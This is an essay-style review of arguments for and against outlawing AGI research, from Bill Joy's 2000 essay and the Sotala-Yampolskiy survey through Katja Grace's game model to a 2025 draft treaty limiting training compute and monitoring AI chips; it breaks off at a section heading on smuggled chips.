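# Outlawing AGI research: Sotala and Yampolskiy's objection and the replies to it

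## The argument over giving up dangerous technologies, 2000 to 2012

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, surveys proposals for dealing with the risk that advanced artificial intelligence might cause harm on a global scale. Sotala worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley that studies such risks, and Yampolskiy at the University of Louisville. They issued the survey as a technical report in 2013, and the journal Physica Scripta published it in its 2015 volume. It covers laws, restraints on AI systems and ways of designing safe ones. The bluntest legal option is to ban the development of advanced AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy did not think a ban was viable, and they drew much of their case from a debate that had started in 2000.

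Sotala and Yampolskiy define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains, including new ones. Narrow AI performs at that level only in particular domains, such as chess. They use this two-way split for simplicity and warn that the real difference may be less clear. Relinquishment means giving up the development of a technology. A dual-use technology has both harmless and dangerous uses. For example, the nuclear power industry generates electricity and also produces material for bombs.

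### Joy's proposal

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in Wired magazine, Bill Joy (2000) called for relinquishment in genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. Joy was a cofounder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, so readers could not easily dismiss him as an enemy of technology.

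Joy was alarmed that the products of these fields could copy themselves, so that one accident might spread, whereas a bomb goes off once. He was also alarmed that the technologies were within reach of individuals. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, and chemical and biological weapons programs had tended to need large-scale work. The new technologies, he wrote, "will not require large facilities or rare raw materials", only knowledge.

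He rejected colonizing space because it would leave most people behind, and shields against rogue nanomachines because they could themselves attack the living world. He concluded that the remaining option was to limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. As a precedent, he cited the unilateral American decision to abandon biological weapons, which was followed by the conventions of 1972 on biological weapons and 1993 on chemical weapons.

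Joy called the problem of enforcement difficult but solvable. Verification, which gives one party justified confidence that another is keeping to the rules, becomes harder the more the forbidden work looks like legitimate work. Nuclear technology had been fairly easy to verify because its civilian and military uses were reasonably separable and instruments could detect the radioactivity from tests. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics had commercial uses everywhere, so Joy expected to need inspections like those for biological weapons "but on an unprecedented scale", online as well as in laboratories, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it.

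His critics hardly needed to add premises of their own. Cheapness was Joy's reason for alarm, and it is just as good a reason to doubt a ban, because the authorities then have to watch every small group. A reply in the magazine Reason made exactly this move. If nearly anyone could work on biotechnology and nanotechnology, as Joy said, people could do the research in secret, and governments had found ways to hide even twentieth-century weapons with treaties and inspections in place. (The writer set the robots aside.)

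### Underground, and in worse hands

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had frightened Joy, agreed with him about the dangers, but in *Promise and Peril* (2000) he objected to Joy's remedy.

Nanotechnology, his main example, is the result of a long trend toward making things smaller. Many projects with different goals are pursuing it, so a government could not close it down as it could a single project. The same work also produces both the benefits and the dangers. In his view, a company or nation that stopped would commit "economic suicide". Since the demand would remain, abandoning a broad field would only push the work underground, beyond the reach of ethics and regulation. He adds that responsible researchers would obey the ban, leaving less responsible ones, such as terrorists, with a monopoly on the dangerous expertise.

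Kurzweil claims that a ban would leave the world worse off than no ban, which is a stronger claim than that a ban would fail. It is also the least supported part of the essay. He gives no example of a banned field that continued underground at its old pace, and a secret project would have to do without open publication, ordinary hiring or paying customers. How much these restrictions matter depends on what the work costs, which he does not discuss.

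Kurzweil accepted some restrictions. He wrote that he and Joy differed over the "granularity" of relinquishment, meaning how broad a range of technology to give up. He proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, which would ban particular dangerous designs but allow other work in the field to continue. One example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, founded by the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, that engineers should not build physical entities able to copy themselves in a natural environment. Another was a ban on self-copying devices that carry their own copying instructions; they would instead have to get the instructions from a secure central server that could block the request. Kurzweil wanted to combine these bans with professional ethics, regulatory oversight, technical defenses and computer-assisted surveillance by the police.

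Each of these examples forbids a property that an engineer can identify in a design. The essay gives no equivalent example for AI, and it is not obvious what one would be.

In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, a 2001 exchange in Technology Review, Kurzweil and the MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos both rejected Joy's proposal. Kurzweil repeated the argument that a ban would drive research underground. Dertouzos thought that people are so bad at judging where a technology is heading that they should not give one up because of a forecast.

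The philosopher Max More, of the transhumanist Extropy Institute, had already answered Joy in May 2000 in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*. He credited Kurzweil with the point that relinquishment cannot work and added a comparison with nuclear weapons. He argued that the world failed to stop their spread, although they terrify people and are relatively easy to detect. It can hardly expect to do better with technologies that are harder to detect and that billions of people want for medicine and material comfort. The comparison is less one-sided than More makes it. Only nine states have nuclear weapons eight decades after the first test, so control of them has failed only in part.

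More also saw a weakness in Kurzweil's compromise of fine-grained limits. Careless or hostile developers would refuse these limits too, he argued, so any restraint would be partial and would disarm responsible developers. He concluded that open societies should speed up development to have the best defenses. He wrote that enforcing relinquishment by coercion would turn a utopian fantasy into a "frightening dystopia", and that in practice relinquishment would bring authoritarian control and still fail to achieve its aim. He left the argument for this to a separate essay. His remark resembles the idea that only a totalitarian state could enforce such a ban, an idea that does not appear in Kurzweil's replies of 2000 and 2001.

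### Other countries, and the missing line

James Hughes, of Trinity College in Hartford, disputed Joy's precedent in a 2001 essay that Sotala and Yampolskiy summarize. He argued that outlawing a technology only moves it to other countries. He also considered biological weapons a bad model, because no country gave up peaceful biotechnology such as vaccine development, and none should have. The summary also includes the point that AGI would offer no clear dividing line between safe and dangerous research, but it is unclear from the wording whether Hughes made this point or Sotala and Yampolskiy added it.

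The claim that a banned technology would move to other countries is made in a single sentence, with no example of this happening. It is plausible if only one country imposes the ban. If every capable state had joined a treaty, there would be nowhere lawful to move, and the claim would then depend on whether members could cheat.

Hughes (2007) discussed cheating at length in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*. He accepted that the dangers Joy described were real and warranted dramatic action, but the record of arms control convinced him that governments could not and would not carry out a moratorium. He argued that fully prohibiting nuclear, biological and chemical technologies had never been politically feasible because of their beneficial uses. The modest progress made had come from agencies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which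 oversees peaceful uses and investigates diversion to weapons. The United States and Russia both refused "anytime, anywhere" inspections of their nuclear facilities. The Biological Weapons Convention had no means of investigation, and the Soviet Union and several other signatories secretly expanded their weapons programs after signing it. This seriously weakens Joy's argument, since the convention was his main reason for hope.

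Hughes also argued that research should stay legal for defensive reasons. A complete ban on work with smallpox or anthrax would stop work on vaccines against them, and a country that gave up nanotechnology or robotics could not prepare for an attack by a country that had not given them up.

Hughes's alternative to a ban was regulation by international agencies with powers of surveillance, backed by sanctions and, as a last resort, military force. He wrote that inspection was losing its value as laboratories shrank, and that for AI research the idea of a "facility" is "completely irrelevant", so monitoring would have to cover the whole global information infrastructure. If that is right, it counts against regulating AI about as much as against banning it, which weakens his position more than he admits. His preference for regulation then rests mainly on the argument that governments might accept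 rules that let them keep the benefits of dual-use technologies.

### Research in a garage

In *Accelerating AI*, the legal scholar John McGinnis (2010) moved the argument from technology in general to AI. He wrote about "strong AI", machines with the general human capacity for abstract thought and problem solving, which is close to what Sotala and Yampolskiy call AGI. He asked what legal prohibition could carry out Joy's proposal.

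McGinnis argued that if the United States stopped alone, rogue nations would have more reason to develop the technology. A ban would therefore need a global agreement, which would face worse versions of the obstacles that nuclear disarmament had met with Iran and North Korea. Strong AI has many possible routes, with more still to find, whereas a nuclear bomb involves relatively few technologies. A bomb also takes infrastructure and resources that most groups other than states lack, while AI research needs so little that people can do it "in a garage", and the institutions doing it were no richer than colleges. McGinnis called verification of a global treaty a "nonstarter" and doubted that a government could enforce a prohibition even on its own residents, because the research has so many profitable uses.

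He was hardest on the scientists' oath. He argued that many scientists would refuse to swear it because they did not share Joy's forecast. Governments would stop others from keeping it for reasons of defense, and private industry would pay people to ignore it. Even a sincere researcher could not be sure of complying, because nobody can tell in advance which discoveries will advance AI. This last point resembles Dertouzos's and is a problem for any law that bans research based on where it might lead.

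McGinnis thought the fears about AI were overblown, so he gave up little by dropping the idea of a ban. He wanted the government to fund "friendly" AI, meaning AI that would not harm humans, through panels of expert reviewers. More important for the later debate, he claimed only that prohibition would fail "under current technology and current geopolitics" and that domestic enforcement would be hard "at least at current levels of technology". His point that AI research could be done in a garage depended on what such research cost in 2010. Hughes had observed that most innovation in the twentieth century came from large academic, corporate and military laboratories, not garages.

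James Miller extended the treaty argument in his book *Singularity Rising* (2012). By Sotala and Yampolskiy's account, he shared McGinnis's view that AGI needs much less infrastructure than nuclear weapons and is much harder to detect. He then considered how governments would behave if they knew this. A treaty deters cheating only to the extent that states expect inspectors to catch them. If a state can run a secret AGI program with little risk, and the first to succeed gains an immense military and economic advantage, most states might violate the treaty even though all of them would prefer a world without the race. Even a government that would otherwise comply might cheat, because it has to assume that its rivals are cheating.

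Miller thought the race could end in war before anyone finished it. A nation that believed it was losing might launch a nuclear first strike, even if it expected retaliation to kill most of its own population. This fits a little awkwardly with undetectable programs, since the attacker would have to know whom to hit, but the scenario requires only a suspicion that a rival is close, and secrecy makes such suspicion more likely. Miller expected a similar race among companies, each taking risks in the belief that a competitor would otherwise take them first.

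### Where AGI begins

In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt thought it unlikely that anyone could guarantee the good behavior of an advanced AGI, but they denied that the only choices were holding back its development or going ahead recklessly. Both worked at the AI company Novamente and favored open-source development.

Sotala and Yampolskiy report Goertzel and Pitt's argument about definitions in a passage on surveillance and regulation, outside the survey's discussion of bans. Goertzel and Pitt held that there is no clear division between narrow AI and AGI, and that attempts to establish criteria for one have failed. They also held that governments were unlikely to regulate AGI over speculative long-term risks, because it has obvious and wide economic benefits and may reach into many industries. Persuading governments to act might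 take an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made the possibility of AGI plain to everyone, and by then full AGI might arrive before negotiators could finish a treaty.

The line they could not find differs from the one in the summary of Hughes. A law against AGI has to define where narrow AI stops, while a law that permits some AGI research has to define which research is safe. Legislators could in principle settle the first question by simply choosing a measurable threshold, and accept that it would cover harmless systems and miss a few dangerous ones. To settle the second, they would need to know what makes an AGI dangerous.

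### Four claims

These arguments contain four claims with different supporters, though people often treat them as the single objection that a ban on AGI research could not work.

| Claim | What it asserts | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Small groups can do the work with modest means | Joy, for all three of his fields; McGinnis and Miller, for AGI |
| Hidden | Authorities cannot reliably find those who break the ban | Kurzweil; More, by comparison with nuclear weapons; Hughes in 2007; McGinnis; Miller |
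| Dual-use | A ban on the dangerous work also hits useful work | Joy; Kurzweil; Hughes in 2001 and 2007; McGinnis; Goertzel and Pitt, on the missing boundary |
| Moves abroad | Work stopped in one country continues in another | Hughes in 2001; More and McGinnis, on the danger of stopping alone |

Each of these arguments can hold without the others. The Soviet biological weapons program was the work of a superpower and still stayed secret, so a project can be hidden without being cheap. Dual use makes a ban costly and unpopular, but it does not stop inspectors from finding a laboratory. Moving research abroad is a problem for national laws, while hiding it is a problem for treaties as well. Cheapness matters most because it supports the claim about hiding. McGinnis and Miller both expected AGI projects to escape notice because they would need so little. If AGI required something scarce, large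 and expensive, their argument would lose its main support, but the arguments from dual use and foreign competition would still stand.

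## What the survey says about outlawing AGI, 2013 to 2015

Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss relinquishing AGI for about a page and reject the idea in three sentences. They say relinquishment has many of the same problems as regulation, "but to a greater extent". They find no precedent for a general, multi-use technology similar to AGI being relinquished "for good", and no theoretical reason to think such proposals would work in the future. They conclude that relinquishment is not "a viable class of proposals". The 2013 and 2015 versions both make these points.

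The survey reviews several proposals. In the nineteenth century, Samuel Butler called for war to the death against machines. Yueh-Hsuan Weng and colleagues considered banning AGI, either permanently or until someone worked out how to reconcile human-centered values with those of a society shared with robots. The environmental writer Bill McKibben wanted AGI research to stop, although he wrote mainly about genetic engineering. Hugo de Garis expected that disagreement over whether to build AGI would lead to open warfare, which others could take as a reason for a ban. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that most writers reject broad relinquishment.

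The survey was meant to be comprehensive. In a note announcing it, Sotala wrote that the 2013 version had 82 pages and over 250 references, and that he had done the vast majority of the work. Each group of proposals ends with a short passage headed "our view". Much of the text before these passages reports other people's arguments, so a claim made there may not be Sotala and Yampolskiy's own.

### The difficulties of regulation

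Readers now associate the survey's verdict on outlawing AGI with the objection that AGI work is cheap, easy to hide, useful for peaceful ends and able to move abroad. Only two of these claims, about peaceful uses and moving abroad, appear in the pages on outlawing AGI, both in the summary of Hughes. The claims that AGI work is cheap and easy to hide appear earlier, in the discussion of regulation, and are based on McGinnis and Miller. The word "underground" appears in neither place. Kurzweil, who used it, gets one sentence, which is about fine-grained relinquishment.

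These claims therefore count against a ban only through the comparison with regulation. Sotala and Yampolskiy think regulation would have to be global, because a single country outside the system might cause a catastrophe. Governments would have to agree on the rules with each other and enforce them at home, and their record on nuclear disarmament and climate change is poor. Sotala and Yampolskiy share McGinnis's worry about one country stopping alone. Developers who think the fears are overblown might follow only the letter of the law, and interest groups would lobby over its contents.

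Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, had suggested that narrow AI could search the results of mass surveillance for secret projects. He also suggested that machine inspectors could have access to everything in a country but be able to report only treaty violations, which would protect other state secrets. Sotala and Yampolskiy answer that surveillance on this scale is ethically problematic and that AGI risk alone would probably not win political support for it.

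How much surveillance a government would need depends on how easily a project could hide. Sotala and Yampolskiy answer McGinnis and Miller that cutting-edge research tends to need major investments, which even modest surveillance might detect. On the next page they cite McGinnis and Miller again and write in their own voice that AGI is much harder to detect than nuclear technology. Both statements can be true, since a project can be harder to find than a nuclear program and still be findable. Quoting only the later one overstates how certain Sotala and Yampolskiy are that a project could stay hidden.

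Despite these difficulties, Sotala and Yampolskiy favor regulation. They point out that international regulation has succeeded for many technologies. They also regard an AGI arms race as one of the worst possible outcomes, and think that even people who doubt regulation would work should try to avoid one.

### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the case against relinquishment looks like this:

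1. Regulating AGI research is very difficult.
2. Giving up AGI involves many of the same difficulties, in a worse form.
3. Nobody has permanently given up a general, multi-use technology similar to AGI.
4. There is no theoretical reason to expect a future attempt to succeed.
5. Proposals with neither a precedent nor a theoretical reason behind them are not viable.
6. Therefore, proposals to relinquish AGI are not viable.

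Sotala and Yampolskiy do not state the fifth step, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

The difficulty of regulation is not enough to rule out a ban, because Sotala and Yampolskiy support regulation despite it. Their objection therefore depends largely on the claim that a ban is worse, for which they give no separate argument. For some of the difficulties, an argument would be easy to supply. A ban would require countries and companies to give up more, so they would be less willing to agree to it and more tempted to cheat, and developers would resent it more.

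The comparison holds for getting people to cooperate, but not clearly for catching those who refuse. Inspectors looking for an illegal project have much the same task under either policy, and a complete ban may make it simpler, since they don't have to separate licensed AGI work from unlicensed. Defining AGI is also about equally hard in both cases.

The survey holds relinquishment to a stricter standard of precedent than regulation. It counts in regulation's favor that "many technologies" have been regulated, without requiring that they resemble AGI. For relinquishment, it requires an example of a general, multi-use technology similar to AGI that was given up permanently. Few technologies are that general, and hardly anyone has tried to give one up, so the lack of successes is weak evidence that an attempt would fail.

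The unstated fifth step is also too strict. Safe AGI had no precedent in 2013 either, yet Sotala and Yampolskiy recommended working on it. Their argument about arms races raises another problem, because if the danger justifies trying regulation despite poor odds, it should also count somewhat in favor of a ban.

### Bans that count as regulation

Some of the proposals listed under regulation include bans. Yampolskiy and a coauthor had proposed review boards for AGI research, modeled on the institutional review boards for university research in medicine and the social sciences. The boards would encourage safety research and restrict AGI research through measures ranging from supervision and funding limits to partial or complete bans. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner suggested a federal board that would review dangerous projects and forbid any that put human survival at undue risk.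 Grant Wilson proposed a treaty that would require states to regulate or temporarily prohibit a line of research if a body of experts found a "reasonable level of concern" about it.

Sotala and Yampolskiy are "generally supportive" of regulation, although they say the best approach is unclear, and they do not exclude these proposals. They therefore favor the class of proposals that includes Wilson's temporary prohibition but reject the class that includes the temporary ban Weng and colleagues considered. They may treat the two classes differently because Wilson's ban would follow from a standing procedure, but they do not say so.

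### Chip factories

The strongest evidence against their verdict comes just before it, in a passage on restricting hardware. Anthony Berglas had proposed outlawing the production of more powerful computers as well as stopping AGI research. He thought that machines as powerful as human brains were very near, so he wanted to reduce the power of new processors and destroy existing ones. According to a footnote, which does not give his reasons, he later stopped believing that anyone could effectively restrict hardware or otherwise prevent AGI.

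The writer Gwern Branwen argued more narrowly that Moore's law, the regular increase in the number of components on a chip, depends on a few expensive, centralized factories that are easy to regulate and that nobody could build in secret.

Branwen's point is a theoretical reason to think that one form of relinquishment could work. Sotala and Yampolskiy write that there seem to be no such reasons, but they do not answer his point first. They could have answered that closing factories leaves existing chips in use, and that better algorithms might make those chips sufficient for AGI. The strength of that answer depends on how much computing power AGI needs, which nobody knew in 2013. Branwen's point does show that a ban should be enforced at the chip plants rather than in garages if people working in garages have to buy their chips from a handful of plants. Later proposals for a ban rely heavily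 on controlling chips.

### McKibben's precedents

McKibben offered historical cases of restraint, and the survey contains a short reply to each.

| McKibben's case | Sotala and Yampolskiy's reply |
|---|---|
| China renounced seafaring in the 1400s | China now has a navy |
| Japan gave up firearms in the 1600s | Japan fought in the Second World War |
| Western countries abandoned the pesticide DDT and CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer | Both had reasonable alternatives, and AGI probably has none |
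| Western countries abandoned genetically modified crops | The United States uses them widely |

The replies about China and Japan show that restraint ended, but they don't show that it achieved nothing. By McKibben's dating, Japan went without firearms for about two centuries before it rearmed in the nineteenth century. It did so under pressure from foreign powers that had never given up guns. This is a better objection than the one in the survey, because it would apply to any country that stopped AGI research alone. The reply about modified crops makes the similar point that some countries can abandon a technology while others carry on.

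The reply about DDT and CFCs is the best of them. People give up a product more readily when something else does the same job. Whether AGI lacks a substitute depends on how much narrow AI can do, and Yampolskiy later took the opposite view on this question.

### Grace's cases of restraint

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, gave a much longer list of precedents in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She was arguing with people who worried about AI but dismissed slowing it down, and she did not discuss the survey. She claimed that the world regularly holds back valuable technologies over safety or ethics. Her examples include nuclear energy, geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), human cloning and early recombinant DNA research, on which biologists organized a moratorium. She also writes that American regulators banned human trials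 of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

Human genetic manipulation is her most useful case against the claim that banned work moves abroad. Many countries have barely pursued it, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it. A scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison. The comparison with AGI is imperfect because the economic payoff from altered children would take a generation to arrive.

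AI Impacts later collected such cases in *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list last revised in October 2023. The group had investigated three of them and marked the others, including CFCs and modified crops, as plausible but not investigated.

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back | Limits of the restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Opposition from climate scientists and activists | A taboo on research broke in 2006 |
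| Nuclear power | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | National bans and costly safety rules | Only some countries; France kept building |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives in the COVID-19 pandemic | Medical ethics, enforced by review boards | At least 60 such trials took place between 1970 and 2018 |

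Yampolskiy and his coauthor took the review boards in the last row as their model for AGI. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (later retitled *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* by AI Impacts), Rick Korzekwa (2023) attributed the boards' power to regulators' incentives. Regulators take the blame when they approve something that goes wrong but get little credit when it goes well, so they have strong reasons to refuse. Korzekwa was careful about applying the cases to AI. It was unclear how much of the forgone value any one company or country could have captured, so the temptation may have been smaller than the totals suggest. A data center training an AI may also look much like one updating a search engine. For someone worried about waste, two nuclear plants are roughly twice as bad as one, but a single powerful AI system might endanger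 the whole world, so a ban that worked as well as the restrictions on nuclear power might still fail.

None of the technologies on Grace's list is as general as AGI, and none has disappeared everywhere for good, so the list does not contradict the survey's literal claim about precedent. It does weaken the inference from that claim, because large economic value evidently does not guarantee that people will pursue a technology.

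Grace also questioned Miller's expectation that countries that see the danger would race. In her simplest model, two players each decide whether to build, and building uses up one unit. A player who builds alone takes the other's ten units, so each does better by building, whatever the other does. She then adds a 50 percent chance that everything is destroyed if either player builds, in which case each loses ten units. A player who builds alone now loses one unit on average, while neither loses anything if neither builds. If the other player builds, a player loses an average of six units by building too and ten by holding back. Each player therefore wants to do what the other does, and neither has a reason to build as long as each expects the other to hold back.

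With Grace's payoffs, restraint becomes stable only if the chance of destruction is above 45 percent. She reports that the median machine learning researcher put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 percent, which would give an ordinary arms race. However, she says that her numbers are made up and that the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of the research. If that loss were 100 units, the threshold would fall to about 8 percent. The result also depends on what each government believes about the danger, and Sotala and Yampolskiy had noted that mainstream academics in their day did not consider AGI a serious threat.

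### Whether a ban has to last for good

Grace did not expect anyone to avoid AGI forever, but she criticized the habit of treating any shorter delay as no delay at all. She argued that even a year or two would give researchers time to work on safety, and that public opinion or relations between countries might change enough to allow a longer halt.

A temporary ban only has to last long enough to serve its purpose. Japan's two centuries without firearms would easily meet that standard, and the roughly three decades between the first geoengineering proposals in 1974 and the end of the taboo might too. Sotala and Yampolskiy hoped that researchers could find a safe design for AGI. A halt that lasted until then would have met their goal, so "for good" was a stricter standard than they needed. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called in 2025 for a ban that would remain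 at least until scientists broadly agree that development would be safe.

The standard makes more sense to someone who thinks safe AGI is impossible. A temporary halt would then only postpone the disaster, although the delay would still have some value for the people alive in the meantime.

### Yampolskiy's change of position

Yampolskiy has come to hold roughly that view. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he argued that advanced AI may be impossible to control fully and that limited moratoriums and even partial bans on certain types of AI deserved consideration. He still wanted more safety research, because it could make AI safer even if never completely safe. In a more hopeful, undated statement on the Future of Life Institute's page *Roman Yampolskiy*, he wrote that a superintelligence aligned with human values would be the greatest invention ever made.

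In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), Yampolskiy favored a pause that depended on capabilities rather than time. Developers could go ahead only once they were able to explain how a system works, predict its intermediate steps, control it and verify it. He expected this to prove impossible, which would make the pause a permanent ban.

He repeated much of the old objection in the same conversation. He said that a pause in one country leaves other jurisdictions free to continue. Training then cost as much as a Manhattan Project, he said, but if a desktop computer became enough, "any kid in the garage" could train a model and regulation would not help. He called much of the existing regulation "security theater" because nobody could enforce it, but he strongly supported all of it because red tape would slow the work and move money from computing to lawyers.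 He accepted most of the objection's premises about enforcement but reached a different conclusion because he valued the delay.

By September 2026 he had dropped the condition. He told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that a pause was not enough and that general superintelligence, a narrower target than the survey's AGI, had to be banned permanently. He wanted the United States and China to press the leading laboratories to stop together, because a company that stopped alone would be replaced. He said local opposition to data centers might limit what the United States could do but was "certainly not a stop", because other places would welcome them.

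He also argued that narrow systems, such as one that only folds proteins, could provide the economic and scientific benefits without the danger. That contradicts the assumption, in the survey's reply to McKibben, that AGI had no reasonable alternative. If he is right, a ban would sacrifice much less than Sotala and Yampolskiy supposed, and governments might be more willing to accept one, but violations would be no easier to find. A permanent ban would also have to keep working as computing got cheaper, and in the 2026 interview he agreed that the cost of using AI was collapsing.

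## Ban proposals and the control of chips, 2023 to 2025

McGinnis pictured AI research in a garage in 2010. By 2023 the most capable systems were trained on thousands of specialized chips, which very few companies can make. According to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Nvidia designs the vast majority of these chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors inside them, mostly with a process that probably only two or three plants support. Two or three companies dominate the supply of the special memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. China has an emerging supply chain of its own. Even so, Branwen's point about chip factories mattered far more than it had in 2013, because a ban could now work by controlling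 equipment that every leading developer has to buy.

### From a pause to a prohibition

The best-known demand of 2023 came in March, when the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The demand was for a "public and verifiable" pause and did not mention chips. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that it did not want to stop all AI research and development. Nobody can reliably tell how powerful a system will be before training it, so "more powerful than GPT-4" is hard to use as a legal limit.

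Demands went further in 2025, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They argued that building it with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction, so if they are right, a six-month pause is nearly useless.

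The Statement on Superintelligence, released in October 2025, is a single sentence. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* gives the full text. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only with scientific agreement on safety and "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. The statement does not specify how the prohibition would be enforced.

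### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues, of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, tried to fill this gap in November 2025 with the full text of a treaty. In 2013, MIRI had issued Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, which called this kind of policy not viable. The survey gave Sotala and Yampolskiy's own views rather than an institutional position, so the treaty is not quite a reversal. Scher and colleagues agree that bans are usually a poor way to handle dangerous technologies, but they make an exception for superintelligence because they think that anyone who built it, anywhere, would endanger everyone.

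The draft measures training runs in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a system can do, but they chose computation because inspectors can measure it in advance.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developers hand over code and data beforehand, use only approved techniques, and need written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
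| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

Developers already train models with more computation than these limits allow. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how large a training run would produce a dangerous system, and because they wanted a margin in case training methods improved. The rule on further training deals with models that anyone can already download. Governments cannot stop people from using these models, but they might be able to stop large modifications.

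The draft also answers the old argument that a ban moves the work abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, another country would take perhaps a couple of years to catch up. They therefore want the two countries to lead a coalition that refuses to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to non-members, with sanctions and, if necessary, more forceful disruption of projects outside it. This works only while members control the supply, which is another reason China's own chip industry matters.

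Dual use is less of a problem for this draft than for a ban on AI in general, because owners could go on running existing models and the draft allows exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues concede that the world would still forgo benefits from more capable AI and that the United States would lose its lead. They also say that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

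### What sixteen chips can do

The draft prohibits anyone from keeping a set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. The H100 is a common Nvidia AI chip, and other chips count as fractions or multiples of it, called H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which is more than most hobbyists can spend but not much for a company.

To estimate what someone could do with 16 chips, suppose that the chips use 8-bit numbers, which make calculations faster but less precise, and that each chip achieves half its maximum speed. Each would then do about 10^15 useful operations per second.

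- Together, the 16 chips do 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second.
- A run of 10^22 FLOP takes 10^22 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) = 625,000 seconds, or about a week.
- A run of 10^24 FLOP takes a hundred times as long, or about two years.

Scher and colleagues get the same results and call their assumptions realistic but optimistic. With 16-bit numbers, both runs would take about twice as long. An owner of 16 chips could therefore reach the lower threshold unnoticed, but would have to run the chips day and night for two years to reach the prohibited one.

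The obvious way around this is to combine several small sets. Ten sets of 16 would cost about $5 million and finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in ten or eleven weeks, if the connections between them didn't slow the run. The draft counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster, wherever they are, and restricts research on training across distant sites.

### Finding the chips

Under the draft, each country would have 120 days to locate every set of chips above the limit, move it into a declared facility and send a register of the chips to an international technical body. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but with inspectors. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger facility and use them remotely. Monitors would follow each new chip from the factory to its installation, and owners would have to give 14 days' notice before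 moving any chips.

The methods for finding a cluster depend on its size. One H100 draws about as much power as an average American home, so a data center with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much as a small city. Satellites can detect the buildings, the waste heat and the transmission lines. Someone might disguise a data center as an aluminum smelter, which also uses a lot of power, so inspectors might have to visit smelters too. For clusters too small to see from above, the authorities would rely on sales records, mandatory reporting, interviews with technicians, payments to owners who come forward, and sting operations against dealers. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult.

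| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Planned registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

The schedule in the last column, from an appendix, follows the time a cluster would need for a prohibited run. The authorities can afford to be slow with small clusters because small clusters are slow too. (The appendix gives the smallest clusters until the second year, which does not fit the treaty's own deadline of 120 days.)

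Inspectors would also have to check what the chips are doing. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, at least with the methods of 2025, so an owner limited to low-bandwidth cables could run a model but not train one. Scher and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough for remote monitoring, so they want inspectors on site until the technology improves.

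A government that wanted to cheat would be harder to deal with than a company. The draft allows inspections of suspicious sites at 24 hours' notice, but only if every member of an executive council agrees. The council's first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Inspectors would still lack the free access that Hughes found missing from nuclear arms control. Under the draft, each government would rely on its own intelligence agencies to detect a large secret project by the other.

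### Smuggled chips

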